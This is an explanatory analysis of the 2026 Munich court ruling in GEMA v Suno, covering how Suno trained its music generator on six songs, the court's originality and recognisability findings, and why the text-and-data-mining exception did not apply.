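# The Munich Suno ruling: how training on and storing GEMA songs was judged to infringe copyright

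## What was the dispute, and what did the court decide?

*GEMA v Suno* is a German copyright case about music made with artificial intelligence. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled that the US company Suno had infringed copyright in six well-known songs. It found that Suno had done so in four ways: copying the songs in the United States to train its music generator, storing the trained model on servers in Germany, offering the generator to users there, and producing recordings in which the songs were recognisable. The court's 42nd Civil Chamber ("the chamber"), which specialises in copyright, decided the case under number 42 O 763/25. Lawyers cite the judgment as LG München I (2026), short for the court's German name, Landgericht München I. The judgment is public and has more than 450 numbered paragraphs.

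### The parties and the six songs

GEMA is a collecting society, a body that licenses and enforces rights for many composers, lyricists and music publishers. It has more than 100,000 members in Germany and represents over two million rightholders worldwide, according to its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

Suno is an online song generator. The user enters lyrics or a description, chooses a style and a title, and within seconds receives two recordings to play, share or download. Registered users can make ten songs a day for free; subscriptions cost $10 a month for 500 songs or $30 for 2,000. Suno released a first test version in July 2023, and by May 2024 more than 10 million people had used it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, the company passed two million paying subscribers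 in early 2026, and investors valued it at $5.4 billion that June. The case concerns two older versions of the generator, 3.5 and 4.

The published judgment does not show all of the composers' names, but King (2026) gives them in full on the legal news site JUVE Patent. Kristina Bach wrote "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a hit in the German pop genre Schlager. Frank Farian wrote the music of "Daddy Cool" and shared the credit for "Rasputin" with Fred Jay and George Reyam. Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens wrote "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". For the sixth song, "Mambo No. 5" by David Lubega and Christian Pletschacher, GEMA sued over the refrain alone. The song reworks an older mambo by Pérez Prado, and GEMA relied only on what Lubega and Pletschacher had contributed.

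GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a broad style such as "Schlager" or "Latino Pop" into Suno, then submitted one of the resulting recordings per song as evidence. Suno did not deny that it had trained on all six songs or that its system had produced these recordings, but it disputed nearly everything else. It argued that the songs were too ordinary for copyright protection. It also argued that its model contained no songs, only statistical patterns expressed in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. Suno attributed any resemblance to the person who typed the prompt, and said that training in the United States was lawful there and not a matter for a German court.

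Suno also denied that GEMA was entitled to sue. A collecting society can enforce only the rights that its members have transferred to it, and there was some doubt about whether GEMA's general contracts covered AI. Between September 2024 and October 2025, GEMA therefore signed supplementary agreements that transferred to it the exclusive right to use the six songs in AI systems. Suno argued that these were unfair standard terms and pointed to differences between the signed versions. The chamber upheld the agreements because their operative clauses matched and the signatories knew exactly what they were for.

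Frank Mertens made no such agreement, and under German law co-authors must act together to grant exclusive rights in a joint work. But each co-author can sue alone to stop an infringement, and the chamber held that Gold and Lloyd could authorise GEMA to do this in its own name. GEMA therefore sought an injunction for all six songs, but damages only for the four that Mertens had no part in.

Finally, Suno objected that GEMA had passed the relevant online rights to two partner organisations, International Copyright Enterprise for licences covering several European countries and the Harry Fox Agency for the United States. The chamber found that International Copyright Enterprise acts in the name of the collecting societies without taking over their rights, and it dismissed Suno's account of the Harry Fox Agency's role as speculation.

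### The law behind the case

Copyright law treats a song as several things with different owners. The musical work is the composition, meaning the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement. The lyrics are a separate work, and the recording has its own rights, which usually belong to a record company. GEMA sued only over the musical works. LG München I notes that the lyrics and the rights in the recordings were not at issue, and that the audio files in the court's records served only to illustrate the compositions. A cover band that plays a hit with its own singer and instruments uses the composition without copying anyone's recording, and the same can be true of a recording that Suno generates from scratch.

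Under the German Copyright Act an author holds exclusive rights, meaning that others need permission for certain acts. Two of these rights carry the case:

- The **reproduction right** (section 16) covers the making of copies. A copy is any physical fixing of a work from which people can perceive it, whether directly or with the help of a device.
- The right of **communication to the public** (section 15(2)) covers conveying a work to the public without handing over a physical copy. One form of it has a name and a section of its own: **making available** (section 19a), where people can reach the work at a place and time they choose, as with on-demand streaming.

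Using an altered version of a work still requires permission under these rights if the original's creative elements remain recognisable in it (section 23).

Copyright exceptions allow particular uses without permission. Suno relied mainly on the text-and-data-mining exception (section 44b), which allows copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has reserved that use. The main American counterpart, fair use, is broader and vaguer. A judge decides whether an unlicensed use was fair by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

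Much of the German statute implements EU directives, which require member states to achieve a certain result but leave each of them to pass the necessary legislation. Section 16 corresponds to Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive of 2001, and Article 3(1) of the same directive covers communication to the public. Section 44b implements Article 4 of the DSM Directive of 2019. German judges must interpret the national provisions in line with these directives, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the directives mean. The chamber therefore relies constantly on that court's case law, even when it applies a German section.

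A regional court is a court of first instance, so it hears the evidence and is the first to decide the case. The judgment here is titled "Endurteil", literally "final judgment", but this means only that the case is over at this level. A higher court can still review the decision. The order accounts for this by letting GEMA publish the result in a newspaper at Suno's expense only once the judgment can no longer be appealed.

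German judgments set out each side's arguments before the court gives its own view. Paragraphs 30 to 105 of this judgment record what GEMA and Suno argued, even where the wording may sound like a finding. The court's own reasoning starts at paragraph 111.

### From the warning letter to the judgment

GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a warning letter (*Abmahnung*) on 17 January 2025. This is a formal demand to stop an infringement, which rightholders in Germany normally send before they sue. GEMA filed its claim on 21 January. GEMA says Suno had ignored repeated requests to take a licence.

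GEMA did not add training to its claim until 21 October 2025. Because the training had taken place in the United States, this brought American law into the German lawsuit. Suno did not consent to the extension, but the chamber admitted it to avoid a second trial, and because much of what the parties had already argued about how the model works and who held the rights was also relevant to the new claim. In November 2025, the same chamber ruled largely in GEMA's favour in a separate case over song lyrics against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

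At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the judges listened in open court to the six originals and to the six Suno recordings that GEMA had submitted. They also questioned a former manager of the late Frank Farian. GEMA's rights in "Daddy Cool" depended on whether Farian had composed the music alone and whether the manager and Farian's daughter could still sign for him after his death. The manager testified on both points, and the judges believed him.

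The court was due to rule on 12 June. In May it postponed the judgment to 31 July for internal administrative reasons unrelated to the merits, according to a court press release reported in *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026* (Wieduwilt, 2026).

### The result

The chamber examined the four acts separately because they did not all fall under the same law. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts judge a copyright infringement by the law of the country for which the rightholder claims protection. That country was the United States for the training copies and Germany for everything else.

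| Act | Place | Governing law | Right infringed | Main defence rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training | United States | US Copyright Act | Reproduction (17 U.S.C. 106(1)) | Fair use |
| Storing the songs in the model's parameters | Germany | German Copyright Act | Reproduction (section 16) | The parameters hold only patterns; in any case the text-and-data-mining exception applies |
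| Offering the model and the application built on it | Germany | German Copyright Act | Communication to the public (section 15(2)) | Suno supplies a tool and plays no central role in giving access to any song |
| Producing the outputs | Germany | German Copyright Act | Reproduction and communication to the public (sections 16 and 15(2)) | The user who writes the prompt is responsible |

The first two rows concern different copies that resulted from training. The first covers the audio files that Suno downloaded, converted and backed up in the United States. The second covers the model itself, as stored on servers in Germany. Of Suno's two best-known defences, fair use therefore concerned only the American files, and the text-and-data-mining exception only the German copy of the model. The chamber did not have to decide whether a model that contains a song is also a copy under American law,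 because GEMA had not asked it to. It also did not have to rule under German law on the files from which Suno assembled its training data, although it remarked in passing that the text-and-data-mining exception can cover such copies.

Based on these findings, the court ordered Suno to stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them, and pay damages in an amount still to be set.

GEMA lost on one point. It first argued that Suno was making the songs available under section 19a, both by offering the generator and through its outputs. The chamber rejected this argument because a user who may have to enter the same prompt up to 176 times cannot call up a song at a time of their choosing. But it accepted GEMA's fallback argument that both acts infringed the general right of communication to the public, so Suno still lost on both.

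GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said the ruling meant that "AI models built on stolen intellectual property have no protection under the law". Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it was considering an appeal and that the decision "rests on a fundamental mischaracterization of how Suno's technology works".

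## How did Suno obtain the songs and train on them?

Suno trained its model on a recording of "Forever Young", a 1984 ballad by the German synth-pop band Alphaville, taken from YouTube. GEMA later typed the song's lyrics into Suno's website and got back a recording in which the Munich court, LG München I, recognised the song. Paragraphs 9 to 28 of the judgment cover what happened in between. They are largely common ground, because German judgments set out the undisputed facts before each side's assertions. The court expressly calls three things undisputed: that Suno trained on the six songs, where GEMA's recordings came from, and that the transformer, one of the model's two neural networks, gives the same result whenever its inputs, parameters and internal state are the same.

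### From YouTube to the training files

YouTube lets visitors listen to "Forever Young" for free but tries to stop them from saving it. It does this with a technical measure called the rolling cipher, which relies on two separate web addresses for every audio or video file. Users can see the address of the page where the video plays, but not the address of the file itself. YouTube generates this hidden address with a complex algorithm that changes often. Someone who copies the visible address therefore gets only the page, and a program that can find the file may stop working when the algorithm changes.

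The hidden address cannot be completely secret, because the player in the user's browser needs it to fetch the music. Stream-ripping software works out the current address much as the player does, requests the file and saves it permanently. Suno obtained all six songs this way.

The parties disagreed about how the law should classify the cipher. Suno called it a copy control, which hinders downloading but does not restrict access to music that anyone can play on YouTube. The chamber counted the bypass against Suno under both the German text-and-data-mining exception and American fair use. Suno also said that YouTube was its only source for the six songs and that it had collected them between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, though its own statement is the only evidence for those dates.

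Each download created a copy, and preparing the files for training created more. Suno converted and reformatted the audio, extracted features from it and produced spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency in a sound over time. It compiled separate data sets for training the model, checking its progress during training (validation) and testing the result, and it kept backups. The chamber treated the downloads, the converted and reformatted versions and the backups as copies under American law. Suno had said that it made some of these files from other file formats and not from the originals, but the chamber held that copies made from other copies also counted.

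Suno also collected metadata such as titles, genres and lyrics from websites that offered it freely, and linked it to the audio files in what the chamber calls "bundles". A bundle for "Forever Young", for example, would link the recording to the song's title, its lyrics and a label such as synth-pop. These links let users later call up musical patterns by typing text. Suno told the court that training strengthens the statistical connections between such metadata and musical properties like key and rhythm.

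The training data contained millions of complete recordings. Excerpts would not have been enough, because musical form develops over minutes and the conventions of a genre show only across a whole piece. For example, the chamber observed that the harmony of "Forever Young" avoids a clear close until the end of the chorus. A ten-second clip from the verse would not reveal that.

### From recordings to numbers

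A neural network processes only numbers, so Suno converted the bundles into small numerical units called tokens. For the audio, this involved cutting the sound into slices of about 10 to 50 milliseconds, depending on the method and the desired quality. At 68 beats per minute, one beat of "Forever Young" lasts just under nine-tenths of a second. If the slices lie end to end, that beat spans 18 to 88 slices, and a four-minute recording spans 4,800 to 24,000.

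Each audio token encodes properties of one slice, such as its loudness, timbre and brightness, the distribution of its energy across low and high frequencies, and whether it contains a voice. The encoding deliberately leaves out detail through quantisation, which replaces finely graded values with the nearest of a limited set, much as a form might record height to the nearest five centimetres.

Suno argued that, because of this loss, nobody could reconstruct any passage of the original recording exactly from the tokens. The chamber also found an exact match hard to imagine, but it noted that quantisation discards detail that human senses can barely perceive. The loss matters less in a case about compositions than it might in one about recordings, since a listener can recognise a melody without the recording's fine detail.

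Suno then turned the tokens into vectors. A vector is a list of numbers that works like coordinates, so tokens with related meanings lie close together. The vectors carry information about the meaning, order and structure of the material.

Training used the vectors to set the model's parameters, which started out as random numbers. Suno adjusted them gradually over many training cycles and billions of calculations. When a transformer is trained, the network usually predicts which token is likely to come next in a piece of training data. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting parameters embody the model's "learned knowledge" (the quotation marks are the chamber's), including the relationship between certain texts and certain sounds.

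The finished model contains no audio files as such, and nobody claimed it did. The central factual dispute was whether it still contained the songs in the form of its parameters, and the chamber found that it did.

The chamber divided the whole process into three phases, drawing on a 2024 Hamburg ruling about LAION, an organisation that compiles image data sets for AI training:

1. Extracting the material, converting it into a machine-readable format and assembling the training data.
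2. Analysing the data and enriching it with further information, which is the training itself.
3. Using the trained model through prompts and outputs.

*Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, a case summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains why the distinction between preparation and training matters. Copies made in the first phase only prepare for the analysis, whereas a song that remains in the parameters after the second is an end result. The bundles don't quite fit this division, because the chamber places the addition of further information in the training phase, but according to its account of the facts, Suno collected the metadata to build the training data set and joined it to the audio before tokenisation.

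### What the two networks calculate

Suno's model combines a transformer with a diffusion network. The chamber describes both in general terms, without giving the number of parameters or explaining how the two networks work together. The court issued three confidentiality orders in February and March 2026, but the published text does not show what they cover.

A generative pretrained transformer, the "GPT" in ChatGPT, continues a sequence one token at a time. Its final layer has one neuron for every possible token. The higher the activation of a neuron, the more likely it is that the corresponding token comes next. A function called softmax converts the activations into probabilities that add up to one. If aᵢ is the activation for token i, the probability of that token is

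pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only three tokens to choose from and activations of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The network's calculations up to this point involve no chance, so the same input, parameters and internal state always produce the same probabilities. Once the network has finished, the system picks a token. If it always takes the most likely one, the result stays fixed. It can instead draw at random, weighted by the probabilities, in which case the first token in the example comes up about two times in three. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next calculation, so a different draw early in a song can change everything after it.

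A diffusion network produces sound by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to the examples and adjusts the parameters until the network can separate the noise from the signal. When it generates audio, the network estimates how much of its input is noise, subtracts part of that estimate and outputs a slightly cleaner version. It repeats these steps until it no longer detects a relevant level of noise. This calculation is also deterministic, so the same noisy input leads to the same estimate. In diffusion models generally, much of the variation between results comes from the random noise each run starts with.

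One prompt can therefore yield many different songs even though the model stays the same. GEMA entered its prompt for "Forever Young", with the style "80s, Synth pop, male voices", 12 times unchanged. At two recordings per prompt, it would have received 24 versions of the song. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), another law firm's note on the judgment, gives a range of four to 176 prompts for the six songs, so 12 is near the lower end.

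Suno argued that this variation showed the generator was designed for creative variety, not replication. GEMA attributed it to randomness that the system adds after the model computes its probabilities. The undisputed description of the transformer supports GEMA on this point, because identical prompts produce identical probabilities. This does not by itself show that the parameters contain any song, since a transformer that had learned only general patterns would do the same.

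### From a prompt in Germany to a finished recording

Users in Germany access the generator through a mobile app or a website that Suno hosts in the United States. They can enter lyrics, a style and a title, upload a sample recording, exclude certain styles, and choose a male or female voice.

The model that answers a German user is also stored in Germany, even if the website is in America. Suno uses an outside provider with edge servers around the world, which are powerful machines placed close to users to reduce the delay between a request and the response. If the model's parameters contain "Forever Young", the servers in Germany hold a copy of the song. In April 2026, after the hearing, Suno stated that it no longer kept any parameters on servers in Germany, but the chamber disregarded the statement because it came too late.

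Generating a song creates further copies. Users can start listening while Suno is still producing the file, because the edge server stores the unfinished recording and streams it to them. Playback places another temporary copy in the working memory of the user's device. Suno then saves the completed recording in separate storage.

Suno argued that Germany hosts a short-lived copy at most, because the edge servers automatically delete their version after a few minutes and the permanent one is in the United States. GEMA disputed that the copies were only temporary. The chamber did not decide the question, because even a brief copy has economic value if it lets Suno offer the instant listening that customers expect.

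Users can download both recordings generated from a prompt as audio (MP3 or WAV) or video (MP4), which creates another copy. They can also publish a recording on Suno's own music service, where other users can play it. People can reach an unpublished recording only through its direct web address.

Suno's generator had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024. For subscribers who use their full monthly allowance, a song costs two cents on the cheaper plan and one and a half cents on the more expensive one. Unlike users of the free version, subscribers may use their songs commercially.

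## Were the songs protected, and were they recognisable in Suno's outputs?

For GEMA to succeed, the six compositions had to qualify for copyright, and Suno's recordings had to contain some of what made them qualify. Suno argued that none of the songs was creative enough for protection, and that its outputs were free new works because no protected element was recognisable in them.

### How original must a song be?

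The threshold for copyright is the same throughout the EU, because the Court of Justice treats "work" as a concept of EU law. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's personality through free creative choices. Copyright covers only the elements that express those choices. LG München I, citing a Court of Justice ruling of December 2025, adds that a work made entirely of familiar elements can be original if the author's creative choices lie in their arrangement.

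In music, German courts look for such choices in melody, rhythm, tempo, harmony and instrumentation. They don't protect musical commonplaces, including the simplest note sequences, well-known rhythms and whatever follows from the ordinary rules of harmony. The chamber accepted that the chord sequence in "Daddy Cool" was familiar but found originality in what Farian had built on it.

The chamber had little difficulty finding that four of the songs were protected. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" has four melodically distinct sections, which is unusual in Schlager, and the section after the chorus climbs even higher than the chorus. In "Daddy Cool", the verse and chorus work as a musical question and answer, with the question starting just after the beat and the answer on it. The melody of "Big in Japan" builds in three steps from verse to chorus while the chords change more and more quickly. "Forever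 Young" is built on a series of falling thirds (a third is the distance from E down to C) that returns in varied form in all three sections.

Suno named other pieces that it considered similar to "Atemlos", including a composition from 1899 and songs by Rosanne Cash and Noah Cyrus. The chamber replied that the step up to the top note is far less dramatic in all of them than in "Atemlos". For "Forever Young", Suno cited Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World". The chamber said that the verses of "Wild World" also move downwards, but it saw no similarity that mattered for copyright and no relevant borrowing from Pachelbel.

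### Two songs that borrow

"Rasputin" resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", so the chamber examined it section by section. The second riff of the intro and the second half of the verse clearly resemble the folk song. The first half of the verse shares parts of the folk song's melody but has features that "Kâtibim" lacks, such as a dotted (long-short) figure on the first beat and a small ornamental run in the third and seventh bars.

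The chorus has no counterpart in the folk song. It switches from B minor to B major, and from a folk-like style to blues harmonies. The chamber also credited the composers for an instrumental intro of almost a minute, which is rare in disco. It found the song original mainly because the composers joined a verse that echoes the folk song to a chorus of their own. Copyright therefore protects this combination, but others can still use the folk tune.

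For the "Mambo No. 5" refrain, Lubega and Pletschacher looped about five seconds of a 1949 recording of Pérez Prado's mambo and added a new vocal part. If the refrain was an adaptation of Prado's piece, they would have needed permission to exploit it. Under section 23, however, it counts as a new work if it keeps a sufficient distance from the older one, meaning that none of the older work's creative elements remain recognisable in it.

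The chamber found that Prado's riff contained no such elements. It relied on the music expert Suno had hired, who described octave basses of this kind as standard in Cuban piano music and the rhythm as derived from generic mambo accompaniments. Lubega and Pletschacher had therefore borrowed only common musical material, and their refrain was a work of its own.

They added something similarly simple, a two-bar motif with two variants. The melody keeps returning to the notes C and B flat while the chords alternate between B flat seventh and E flat major. The bass also alternates between two notes. The chamber heard this repetition as a deliberate device, the musical equivalent of reading out a list. But anyone may write a repetitive refrain, so the protection can cover only this particular melody and its interplay with the bass and chords.

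### What Suno's expert conceded

Suno's own expert found creative elements in five of the six songs, although Suno claimed that none was original: the second half of the chorus in "Atemlos", the string riffs in "Daddy Cool", the vocal melody of "Big in Japan", the intro and the closing trumpet melody of "Forever Young", and, to a slight degree, the new melody in the "Mambo No. 5" refrain. The chamber mentions no such finding for "Rasputin".

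Some of these concessions did little to weaken Suno's case. Its output for "Forever Young" lacks the trumpet solo at the end of the song, and Suno argued that it also contains nothing corresponding to the intro. If the song's originality lay mainly in those passages, the output had taken almost none of it. The chamber found that the originality lay mainly in the sung melody, which the output follows almost note for note. Suno could not make the same argument about "Big in Japan", because its own expert had credited the vocal melody with originality.

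GEMA's claim over training in the United States also required the songs to be protected under American law. Without repeating its analysis, the chamber concluded that songs that meet the European standard of originality also meet the American one. It quoted a 2020 appeal ruling, in a case against Led Zeppelin, that the American bar is "famously low".

### What the outputs shared with the songs

Suno infringed copyright if listeners could recognise at least one of a song's creative elements in the output. The copy did not have to be exact, and even a small part of a song would be enough if it expressed the composer's own creation. The chamber did not have to decide whether an output was a copy or an adaptation, because any recorded adaptation is also a reproduction.

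Unlike the "Mambo No. 5" refrain, which took only a generic riff from Prado, Suno's outputs were not sufficiently distant from the original songs under Section 23. They contained the melodies and structures on which the songs' protection rested.

| Song | What the chamber recognised in the output | Differences it found immaterial |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | All four sections, the same key and tempo, an almost identical chorus melody | No leap to the high B before the chorus; the bridge melody enters one and a half bars early; no intro or outro |
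| "Daddy Cool" | The question-and-answer phrases, the chorus melody, a simplified bass riff | Some different chords and string lines; a keyboard in place of the funk guitar |
| "Rasputin" | The same rhythm in verse and chorus; a folk-like verse followed by a bluesy chorus in a major key | The chorus moves to D major instead of B major, with a partly different melody; most of the instrumental parts are missing |
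| "Big in Japan" | A counterpart for every note of the verse melody; the falling motif F–E–D; the wide leaps of the chorus | Slower chord changes before the chorus; cruder synthesiser riffs; no groove figures |
| "Forever Young" | The falling thirds; a verse melody that differs by one passing detail; its unresolved ending on A | Several simplified or altered chords; a doubled beat; no trumpet solo |
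| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | The five-note upbeat, the repeated return to C and B flat, the alternating bass | Occasional C flats in place of C; one bass note an octave lower; no samples from Prado's recording |

The C flats are an example of how the chamber dealt with wrong notes. In E flat major, C is a major sixth above the home note, and C flat, one piano key lower, is a minor sixth. The output sometimes uses C and sometimes C flat. In the chamber's view, the C flat sounds at most like slightly flat singing, and a listener would not take it for a different melody.

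The chamber was less emphatic about "Daddy Cool" than about the other five songs. It had "no doubt" that those five were recognisable, then added that the original elements of "Daddy Cool" were recognisable too. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes "no doubt" as if it applied to every output. The chamber's caution makes sense, since any songwriter can use question and answer. The similarity counts only because the output also follows the melody, with small changes.

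"Rasputin" is arguably the hardest of the six findings to defend. The chorus takes nothing from the folk song, but it is also where the chamber recorded the clearest differences in melody. The chamber disregarded these differences because the output's chorus has exactly the same rhythm as the original, and because its melody runs like a second, lower voice to the original tune, so a listener still hears the original in it. But GEMA had entered the lyrics, and the chamber accepts elsewhere that syllables and stresses can affect how long notes last and where they fall.

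The verse offers better support. The output has the same rhythm as "Rasputin" there too, and rhythm is one of the features that distinguish the first half of the verse from "Kâtibim". This suggests that the output follows the composers' version of the tune rather than the folk song, although the chamber did not say so explicitly.

The reasoning also fits poorly with the chamber's own legal standard. Following the Court of Justice, the chamber held that a work's distinctive details matter more than the overall impression. Yet it repeatedly dismissed differences in detail because they barely change what a listener hears. For example, the explosive rise to the top note in "Atemlos" had helped establish the song's originality by distinguishing it from Suno's examples, but the chamber dismissed the fact that the output leaves out the leap that prepares it.

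The chamber also noted that the outputs for the two Alphaville songs, "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", come close to the cool synthesiser sound of the originals. GEMA had asked for 1980s synth pop in both prompts, and copyright does not protect the sound of a genre. Neither point changes the result, because the chorus of "Atemlos" is almost identical and the Alphaville melodies match nearly throughout.

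### Why the judges trusted their own ears

Suno asked for a court-appointed expert on both originality and recognisability, and the chamber refused both. In German case law, originality depends on how a piece strikes people reasonably familiar with music and open to it, and recognisability on the average listener's impression. As the trade news site PPC Land points out, the chamber counted its judges in both groups.

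As well as listening, the judges studied scores and six reports from experts hired by the parties, five from GEMA and one from Suno. For the notation they worked mainly from one of GEMA's reports, which they considered the most complete, and noted that Suno's transcriptions differed only in places. They accepted that a court may in exceptional cases need its own expert to assess originality, for instance that of an extremely short sequence of notes, but did not consider this such a case.

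The refusal is easy to defend on recognisability. A trained musicologist hears more than the average listener does, so their opinion would not show whether the average listener would recognise a song. The refusal is harder to defend on originality, because judging whether a song's phrases were already commonplace when it was written takes knowledge of other music. The judges depended for this on experts whom the parties had chosen and paid.

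The concessions by Suno's expert make this less of a problem for five of the songs. They also help with the "Mambo No. 5" refrain, which rests on a two-bar motif and so comes closest to the exception for very short sequences. There was no such concession for "Rasputin", and the chamber decided for itself how much the composers had added to the folk song.

Simmons & Simmons expect expert evidence to be "critical" in disputes of this kind, mainly on how models are trained and how they produce outputs. Expert evidence on the music also mattered here, because Suno's expert report gave the chamber some of its best evidence in GEMA's favour.

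Suno also complained about the timing of a brief on recognisability that GEMA filed on 3 March 2026, six days before the hearing. The chamber gave Suno until 7 April to respond and found that the brief had not delayed the case.

### Could GEMA enforce these rights?

The chamber did not test the supplementary agreements for fairness, although Suno had wanted it to. German courts can review standard terms for fairness, but not the core of the bargain, which here was the transfer of AI rights to GEMA. The chamber therefore checked only whether the clauses were clear and whether they would have surprised the composers, and found no fault on either count. Suno also suggested that the composers might already have given their AI rights to someone else, but the chamber disregarded this because Suno offered no specific facts.

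The paperwork for "Mambo No. 5" was the messiest. One of the three signed versions did not specify how to divide the revenue, and the other two gave different splits. Two versions named Prado's legal successor as a party, but the successor never signed. However, GEMA needed no rights from Prado's side, because the chamber had found that the refrain was a work of its own. The chamber added that GEMA could have sued even if the song as a whole were an adaptation, because adapters own the copyright in what they contribute and can grant rights in it without the original author's consent. That consent is necessary only for exploiting the adaptation.

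For the two Alphaville songs, GEMA relied on Gold and Lloyd's right to seek an injunction without Mertens. Their supplementary agreements were worded as a transfer of exclusive rights, which was ineffective without Mertens's signature. However, the chamber read them as at least permitting GEMA to pursue this claim. Under German procedural law, someone who sues over another person's right also needs a legitimate interest of their own. GEMA had an economic interest because it manages the two composers' works.

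Gold and Lloyd also gave GEMA express permission between 24 February and 1 March 2026, in an agreement completed on 2 March. They could do this until the hearing ended on 9 March, so GEMA could sue even if the earlier agreements were invalid.

Citing a legal commentary, Suno objected that such an arrangement can harm a co-author who has not agreed to it. The chamber replied that the injunction was aimed at an outside infringer, not at Mertens.

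The American part of the claim also needed a basis in US law. The chamber cited a 2025 California ruling in a case against Miley Cyrus, under which co-authors can sue separately for an injunction and pass this right on to a successor. The comparison is loose because GEMA did not take over Gold's or Lloyd's share of the songs and had only their permission to sue. The chamber did not discuss this difference.

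## Why did the text-and-data-mining exception not apply?

Suno mainly argued that the model stored in Germany contained no copies of the songs. If the judges found that it did, Suno said, the text-and-data-mining exception in section 44b allowed those copies. This exception is the main rule in European copyright law that lets a company copy works it has not licensed in order to train AI.

LG München I rejected this defence on two grounds. The court found that the model had memorised the songs, meaning that training had fixed them in its parameters in a form it could reproduce. Storing a song this way serves no further analysis, so the exception does not cover it. Suno also lacked lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed the rolling cipher that YouTube uses to prevent downloads. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* correctly calls the two reasons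 independent, since the lack of lawful access does not depend on memorisation and either reason alone would have defeated the exception.

### What the exception allows

The statute defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital works to gain information, "especially about patterns, trends and correlations". For example, a linguist might count how often a word appears in a million newspaper articles, or a musicologist might find out which chord most often follows which in ten thousand pop songs. Neither needs permission for the analysis itself, because copyright protects what an author has created and not facts about it. But the analysis first requires machine-readable copies of the articles or songs, and making those copies would normally infringe copyright.

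Section 44b, which implements Article 4 of the DSM Directive, permits the working copies on four conditions. Whoever makes them must do so for text and data mining, have lawful access to the work, and delete the copies once they are no longer needed for the mining. The rightholder must also not have reserved the use. For works available online, a reservation counts only if it is machine-readable.

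Authors receive no payment for copies made under the text-and-data-mining exception. The chamber explained that copies made purely for analysis do not affect an author's interest in exploiting the work, since nobody listens to or reads them for their own sake. Most of its reasoning on the exception builds on this premise.

The chamber agreed with Suno that the exception in principle covers AI training, a point on which legal scholars disagree. EU legislators knew about such training when they adopted the directive in 2019, because the European Commission had described it in a policy paper on AI a year earlier. Even if they had not known, the exception would cover training, because the directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) call for rules that will not hold back future technology. The German legislature's explanatory notes to section 44b also mention machine learning.

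The chamber cited the Hamburg Higher Regional Court, which had taken the same view in the LAION case on 10 December 2025. A photographer had sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while compiling its data set of image links and captions, and he lost at both levels. The two rulings are consistent because LAION copied the picture to check whether it matched its caption, and the case did not concern a trained model containing the picture. The Munich chamber would place this copy in the first phase, the assembly of training data, where it would also apply the exception.

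GEMA and Suno argued about more conditions than the chamber needed to decide:

| Condition | GEMA's argument | Suno's argument | Chamber's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made for text and data mining | Songs in the model serve no further analysis | The exception covers copies at any stage, including after training | Not met |
| Lawful access | Suno bypassed the rolling cipher | The cipher was not an effective measure, since Suno got past it | Not met |
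| Deletion when no longer needed | The exception cannot justify a permanent copy | No separate argument | None |
| No reservation of rights | Both GEMA and YouTube had reserved the use | Neither had done so effectively | None |

### A song that stays in the model serves no analysis

Training falls under the exception as long as it extracts information. For example, it might identify from thousands of recordings that 1980s synth-pop ballads often set a falling melody over slow chords. The chamber saw no infringement in the analysis that finds such patterns, and it accepted that developers may transfer them into a model's parameters. But Suno's model had also stored the melody of "Forever Young" itself. In the chamber's view, training had gone beyond text and data mining and produced an additional copy of the work.

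The exception did not cover the copy of a song in the finished model, because nobody goes on to analyse the song there. Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining", and section 44b likewise requires the copy to be necessary for the mining. The chamber considered this wording too clear to allow a broader reading in the interest of innovation. It added that the directive's recitals also provide for a high level of copyright protection and for rightholders to continue licensing uses outside the exception.

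Suno argued that if a company has collected data for mining, the exception covers copies of that data at any time, whether they arise during training or in a later process. On this reading, only the purpose of the original collection matters. The chamber instead considered the purpose of each copy, so the exception does not cover later copies made for other purposes, even if the data was first collected lawfully.

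Suno also argued that the explanatory notes to a 2017 German law showed that legislators wanted to permit every copy that accompanies mining. The judges objected that the notes concerned an older exception for scientific research only, and that according to the notes, the analysis is free but copying protected content requires permission. They also found it unclear why the notes to a German statute should determine the meaning of an EU directive.

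The chamber then asked whether it could extend the exception by analogy, on the assumption that legislators had overlooked memorisation. An analogy requires an unintended gap in the law and a comparable balance of interests. The chamber did not decide whether there was such a gap, because it found that the balance of interests was not comparable. The directive gives authors no payment because legislators expected mining to do them only minimal harm, whereas a copy in the model does lasting harm to their ability to exploit the song. The risk of memorisation also originates entirely with the developer, and an analogy would shift all of it to the composers.

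Once the chamber had found that the model memorised the songs, it could hardly have applied the exception. It defines memorisation as taking over more than "mere information such as patterns and correlations", and section 44b defines mining as the extraction of exactly that kind of information, so anything memorised falls outside the exception almost by definition. An appeal would therefore have to attack the factual finding that the model memorised the songs. If a higher court found only patterns in the parameters, there would be no copy of the songs in Germany, and Suno would not need the exception for its model.

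The chamber could have further supported its conclusion by citing the duty to delete. If the model were a mining copy, Suno would have had to delete it when training ended, which is when the model becomes useful. This suggests that the exception is meant for working copies, not products. It is also hard to see how a copy on German edge servers, which exist to give customers quick answers, could serve analysis, even if the analysis that produced it was lawful.

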